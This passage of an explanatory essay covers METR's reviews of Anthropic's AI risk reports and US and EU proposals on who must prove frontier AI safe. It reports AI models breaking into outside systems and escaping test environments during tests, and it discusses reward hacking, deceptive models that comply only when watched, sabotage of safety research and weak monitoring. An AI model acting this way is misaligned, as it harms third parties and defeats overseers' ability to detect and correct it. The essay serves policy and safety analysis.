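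The overall rating is the hardest to test. It concerns catastrophes, and breaking into a few companies' systems doesn't count as one, so almost nothing short of a catastrophe could contradict the rating. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

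Anthropic changed how it runs its tests as well as what it says about them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company responded to the incidents with measures including more thorough monitoring, better isolated test environments, and requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic has also added the missing kind of exercise to its tests, but says other gaps probably remain.

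### METR's October review

METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company has since promised outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

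Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. This is less reassuring than it sounds, and the differences between three kinds of safety argument help explain why. A developer can argue that an AI model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.

Inability is usually the easiest to establish, because testers can ask the model to attempt the dangerous task and watch it fail, provided it is really trying. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Testers can examine safeguards by deliberately attacking them, though only with attacks they can think of. The claim that a model would not try is the hardest to support, because it covers every situation the model might meet, including those where it has good reason to think nobody is watching.

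Anthropic's report uses all three. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with its conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

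METR therefore accepted the rating largely for a reason that weakens with each new model. If Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, a rating of "low" in its next report would be weak evidence that the risk was still low.

### What METR relied on in March

METR had accepted a similar conclusion seven months earlier, partly on different grounds. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed the new version as well. METR also had its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. Some of its confidence came from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident.

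Weeks of use by a very large number of people are an effective way to find common problems. They would reveal little about sabotage inside Anthropic, which the public cannot see, or about a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. The phrase "no major incident" also covered only incidents that someone had noticed. In January, an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test, and the transcript was still unread in Anthropic's files while METR wrote its review. This does not contradict what METR wrote, since the incident happened before release and without the usual safeguards.

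METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February risk report's argument that catastrophe from automated AI research was very unlikely.

### Just under two, or just over

METR examined automated research again, this time with far better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

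In the August report, Anthropic also considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its research progress from the rate before AI assistance, which it treats as an early warning of greater danger. In the public version, it acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

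METR's own estimate, based on benchmark scores since October 2025, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

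The evidence could neither prove that the models had crossed the threshold nor rule it out, so the answer depended on the burden of proof. Under the old rule, which Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in May 2025, being unable to rule it out would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. When Anthropic publicly wrote "not yet," it reported its best guess and left out this uncertainty.

The estimate also affects how long any argument from inability can remain valid. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much in the six months between risk reports as they used to in a year.

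### Evidence that the public cannot see

On the same day, METR published the assessment behind this estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

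This is a better reason than embarrassment, and for a company worried about a race it is partly a safety reason. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, on a question where competent people could disagree. Cotra argues that outside researchers should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, partly because that is how anyone could tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

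Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR cannot do the job at all. The essay responds to a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it, and that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties would probably require an accountant to decline an audit.

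The charge about closeness is the weakest of the three, given METR's published work. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called its report "far from adequate", or suggested that it might have crossed its own warning threshold. QinetiQ, which approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it, was a far worse check. Still, a friendly evaluator can publish criticism and also be lenient in ways outsiders never see, and the redactions make that harder to rule out.

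The objection about power is much stronger. A bank supervisor can demand documents and is backed by a regulator that can restrict the bank. METR can publish its findings, with any redactions it has agreed to, but it cannot stop a release. Its agreement to investigate the four incidents gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and any extension requires Anthropic's consent.

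## Advanced AI: who should have to prove what before release

METR cannot keep a model off the market, but the US government has started to do so informally. According to the Center for American Progress, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI in effect needed permission, but it was unclear what a company had to show to get it. In August, Kirsten Gillibrand's office (2026) released a letter from senators asking the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

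Several proposals in Congress would write the rules into law. Their supporters disagree about who should have to prove what, and some critics doubt that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need any proof in advance.

### Showing that the risk is low

In 2023, some AI model testers treated a model as safe if they found no evidence of danger. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, objected that developers should have to provide evidence of safety. A small team with limited access can easily miss a flaw, and under the testers' rule, the flawed model could then be treated as safe.

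Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a proposal in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would list the catastrophes that matter and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer of a very capable system would then have to show that its work stayed below those limits. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock from automation.

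The approach comes from nuclear power, where a reactor's designer has to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. The proposed limits for AI have no unit, so 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each company or each year. If it applies to each release, and companies release 50 such models a year with independent risks, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, 50 times higher than if the limit covered all releases in a year.

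Wasil and colleagues want technical evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. One test of whether a developer understands its models' internal reasoning uses a hundred models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. An unknown number of them follow instructions only when their inputs suggest that someone is watching, and the developer has to pick out these deceptive models. If half are deceptive, someone guessing at random would get the first twenty right only about once in a million attempts, so a good score would be hard to achieve by luck. But it would only show that the developer can detect deception that somebody put there on purpose, and deception that arose by accident might look different.

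Nobody could have supplied much of this evidence in 2024. Wasil and colleagues wrote that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier models. They also proposed evidence about the company itself, such as its protection against theft, its emergency plans and an outside review of its safety culture. A regulator could check these today, although a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

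### One attempt or many

People have made most technologies safer by using them and fixing what went wrong, so anyone who demands evidence of safety in advance should explain why AI is different. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but that later, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In their view, engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but those ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

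Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers almost no evidence. (They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay opens by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world.) They argue that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They think the same is true of the idea that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous aims. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence.

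Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's main analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them with other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, and people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too.

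This is a reasonable criticism of the analogy, but the comparison with cookies is weaker. People trust their colleagues' baking because they have eaten a lot of it and hardly anyone has been poisoned. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems more capable than people. "Implausible" is also too loose a standard. Most people would call a 1% chance of disaster implausible, but if the loss is 999 times the benefit, 1% is ten times too high. To say that the risk is low enough, Barnett and colleagues would need a search that was likely to find the danger if it existed, not just a lack of evidence for danger.

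Claude models have since provided specific evidence by breaking into real organisations during tests. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, so this is much less than Yudkowsky and Soares predict. It is closer to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, and Barnett and colleagues already counted that among the plausible risks.

### Does this argument forbid every new technology?

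Barnett and colleagues make a stronger objection when they call the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its aims, because its developer trained it to sound friendly. That is a fair point, since a test that a dangerous model would also pass provides little evidence of safety, and they are not making Earl Warren's mistake of treating good behaviour as a sign of danger. But if *nothing* observed in a weaker system could be evidence about a stronger one, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof.

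Taken that far, the argument would also have stopped electricity. In the 1880s no company could have shown that electric power would never kill anyone, or predicted everything people would plug in a century later. But a company could wire one street, where a fault would do limited damage. Newness is therefore a poor reason to require extensive proof in advance, and a better one is that even a small trial could cause harm that nobody can limit or undo.

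Critics should have to describe a believable route from a particular kind of system to irreversible harm, and to say what evidence would reassure them. They should not have to show that the harm will happen, as NASA in effect asked Thiokol's engineers to do. Wasil and colleagues apply their proposal only to highly capable systems, which excludes most software. Laws usually draw this line by the amount of computation used in training. That is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to check.

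### Can developers learn from a failure that nobody can undo?

Barnett and colleagues argue that there will be more than one attempt at controlling advanced AI, because they expect AI systems to pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. AI systems at a similar stage would resist control only in some circumstances, and people would have time to notice and correct problems. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing what went wrong and fixing it.

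That record is good evidence about failures that users notice and survive. It is weaker evidence about whether a survivable failure will come before an irreversible one. Suppose a certain kind of flaw causes an average of twenty survivable incidents for every irreversible one, and the incidents come in random order. The chance that the irreversible one comes first is 1 in 21, or about 5%. If developers notice only a tenth of the survivable incidents, they get an average of two warnings for every irreversible incident, and the chance that the irreversible one comes before any warning rises to 1 in 3. Developers can miss warnings, as Anthropic did when it overlooked its earliest incident for months.

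Assuming random order is also optimistic, because a model working against its developers would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that a model would do this, but if one did, counting past incidents would be useless.

Barnett and colleagues compare AI with genetically enhanced humans, whom people could also make safer over many generations. But a human generation takes decades to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months. Somebody has to make the intermediate stages of AI development long enough to learn from. The iterative approach therefore supports limiting how quickly companies move from one stage to the next, rather than letting each company set its own pace.

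### Is a burden of proof a ban?

The most common practical objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so such a law would in effect ban these models. This is correct if "proof" means formal proof. A mathematician can prove that a program never makes a memory error because that property can be specified precisely, but nobody can write a precise specification of "does no serious harm".

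The tools for weaker kinds of proof are also immature. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were too new to allow good quantitative analysis. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that a federal proposal relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The institute expected these to take years to develop.

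Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers usually reply that they want evidence, which can be more or less convincing. For example, a developer might show that skilled attackers spent thousands of hours trying to make a model help with a weapon and failed.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. The model would have to pass a test that catches 99% of dangerous models. If the best available test catches only 90%, a model that passes still has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, ten times the limit. The rule therefore bans this model until somebody invents a better test. A second model, so limited that the regulator puts its risk at 1 in a million before any testing, could go on sale immediately. So a strict standard would ban some models, but it would not have to ban them all, contrary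 to what critics claim.

A regulator can also ask for less evidence when a mistake would be easier to correct. A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with a few hundred customers and switch the model off if something goes wrong. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can copy them and the company cannot get them back. Publishing the weights should therefore require stronger evidence than a small trial does.

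Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that strict rules could slow down the careful companies and let a careless one reach dangerous capabilities first. A law can prevent this among the companies it covers, but not in countries without such a law. The second is that a fixed set of tests would become the definition of safety. Companies would train their models to pass, and the tests might miss a model that behaved well only during testing. Regulators could reduce this danger by also accepting evidence about how a company trained its model, since it may be easier to avoid creating a deceptive model than to recognise one afterwards. Medicines regulators are criticised for the opposite problem, keeping useful products from people who need them, and an AI regulator would be too.

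### What the laws and proposals require

None of the federal proposals below had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff announced that he was introducing the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that bill went to two House committees on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since produced a revised version.

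| Law or proposal | Who has to show what, and to whom | Standard | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | The developer has to get a new regulator's approval, with independent organisations checking the model. | Evaluations that the regulator sets up | The model stays unreleased. |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | The developer has to satisfy government evaluators working inside the company. | Government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary can block the model. |
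| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The largest developers have to satisfy an auditor. To halt a model, the Commerce Secretary has to justify the order. | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for an order, the risk must be imminent | The model stays in use unless the Secretary acts. |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | The government has to persuade a federal judge that a model is dangerous. | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | The model stays in use. |
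| California's SB 53 (law) | The developer has to publish how it manages catastrophic risk. | Largely the developer's own framework | The model can go on sale, but breaking the rules can bring fines. |
| EU AI Act (law) | The developer has to assess and reduce serious risks, under the European Commission's supervision. | Evaluations that reflect the state of the art | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model. |
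| Strict liability (a proposal for the courts) | The victim has to show a court that the model caused the harm. | More likely than not | The victim gets no compensation. |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The Act is the closest of these to medicines law, because a developer that supplied no evidence could not sell its product. Schiff had already written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard.

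The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Those evaluators would depend less on what a company chose to tell them. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. The draft would also let CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that tests AI, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. That would help preserve the intermediate stages that Barnett and colleagues rely on, although they might not welcome the measure.

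According to Hashim and colleagues, the main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it, including the new standards for developers, would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A regulator that approves models in advance also needs enough expert staff to keep up. The EPA has missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, and AI companies release new models much faster than the EPA completes those reviews.

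California started with a lighter burden. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that SB 53 addresses. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The law therefore aims to produce evidence for later rules. It requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it penalizes them if they break their commitments. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the transparency rules in a June federal draft closely followed the state laws. The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own commitments, so they can make them easy to keep. SB 53 makes it harder to hide a poor safety argument, but it does not give anyone the power to reject one before release.

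The EU AI Act comes closer to a true burden of proof. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. A developer who disagrees has to convince the Commission. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can release them without prior approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict or recall a model, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

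### Benefits against catastrophe in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets two standards of proof. Under one of them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If auditors read this as a comparison of expected values, it is nearly the rule p < B/(B + L) from the start of this subject. For a model with benefits of $100 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $10 trillion, it would allow a risk of about 1%. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit a thousand times stricter for the worst catastrophes.

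Failing this test would not automatically stop the model. The auditor would have to alert the government only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to do so within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

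The orders expire, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding of danger. This protects companies from an official who never reconsiders an order, but it also means that the model can eventually run again if there is no new evidence either way. American drug law was similar before 1962, when a new drug was approved by default if the FDA did not respond.

*Congress moves at tech pace* identifies another gap. Only the auditors of the largest developers, about five companies, would have a duty to alert the Secretary to an imminent risk. Smaller developers would have to report incidents to an official with no duty to pass the reports on and no power to demand documents or testimony. But a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it did no harm, which the essay interprets as including escapes from a test environment. This information would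 help critics who could not obtain it on their own.

Trahan's revised version keeps the independent auditors and the power to block models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two bills, and unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Earlier in the autumn, Senate negotiators were working on another draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models and would override state laws.

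A coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged the Senate in September to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. Who sets the standards matters more than who carries out the tests, because an independent auditor who checks a company against its own framework may find that the company followed it faithfully even if the framework is bad.

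### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model threatened to cause at least $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

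Anthropic's draft bill would place a heavy burden of proof on the government, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

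This looks much like the old law on asbestos, under which the EPA had to win in court while the product stayed on sale. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the standard as a "foreseeable, imminent risk", and the word "imminent" makes it even harder to meet. A model about to cause an accident that would kill 60 people would clearly meet it, but a model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people within the next few years might not, although the expected number of deaths is 1,000.

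There are good reasons to involve a judge. Blocking a widely used model would disrupt many people's work, and an administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft largely to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. But the model doesn't have to keep running until the hearing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can halt it first and justify the order afterwards. If the danger is real and irreversible, a hearing held while the model is still running could come too late to be of any use. If the model is halted first and the company wins its case, the company loses some weeks of sales.

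The draft also depends on evaluators, whom the companies could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence or have to meet a government standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The concern has a precedent, since the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off without reading the work. It is becoming urgent because the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

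Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the episode better but defended its overall safety record.

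### Release can be too late

Most arguments about AI and the burden of proof concern the public release of a model. Release is nearly the right time to require proof for a medicine, since a drug that is locked away harms nobody. But an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did, and a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent that harm.

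A company's own use of its models can also be riskier than its customers' use. The newest models usually run inside the company first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and may write the code for their successors. A company could meet every condition for public release and still be exposed to the risk that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research.

To deal with this, the SAFE AI Act requires tests before internal use, and the July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend such use. Neither would prevent harm during the tests. To prevent that, a developer would need to show something much more modest before the first test, such as that the test computers could not reach the internet. A network connection is far easier to check than a model's intentions, and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July began with a connection that nobody had checked properly.

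### Paying afterwards

Strict liability would let developers release a model without proving anything. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which is dangerous even when everyone is careful. Whoever does the blasting pays for the damage, even if they took precautions. For AI, a court might let the victim recover the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the customer using it.

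This would spare judges from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. It would also give developers a reason to look for failures no regulator had thought of, because they would be liable for the harm those caused too. A version of the idea in the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Porcaro admits that a court might refuse to impose strict liability. American courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and many AI incidents involve stolen data or lost money. State legislatures could extend it to those harms. The victim would still have to show which model caused the harm, which may be difficult. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which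 had by then contacted the FBI. Requiring developers to keep records of what their models do would make such claims easier to prove.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a model that could cause $10 trillion of damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would expect to profit from releasing the model only if the risk of disaster was below about 1 in 1,000. Because it can lose only its $100 billion, it would expect to profit even at a risk of up to 9%.

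Lawmakers could narrow this gap by making developers buy insurance, although no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. Before agreeing to cover a model, an insurer would want to know how likely the model was to cause a disaster, so the developer would have to produce evidence in advance.
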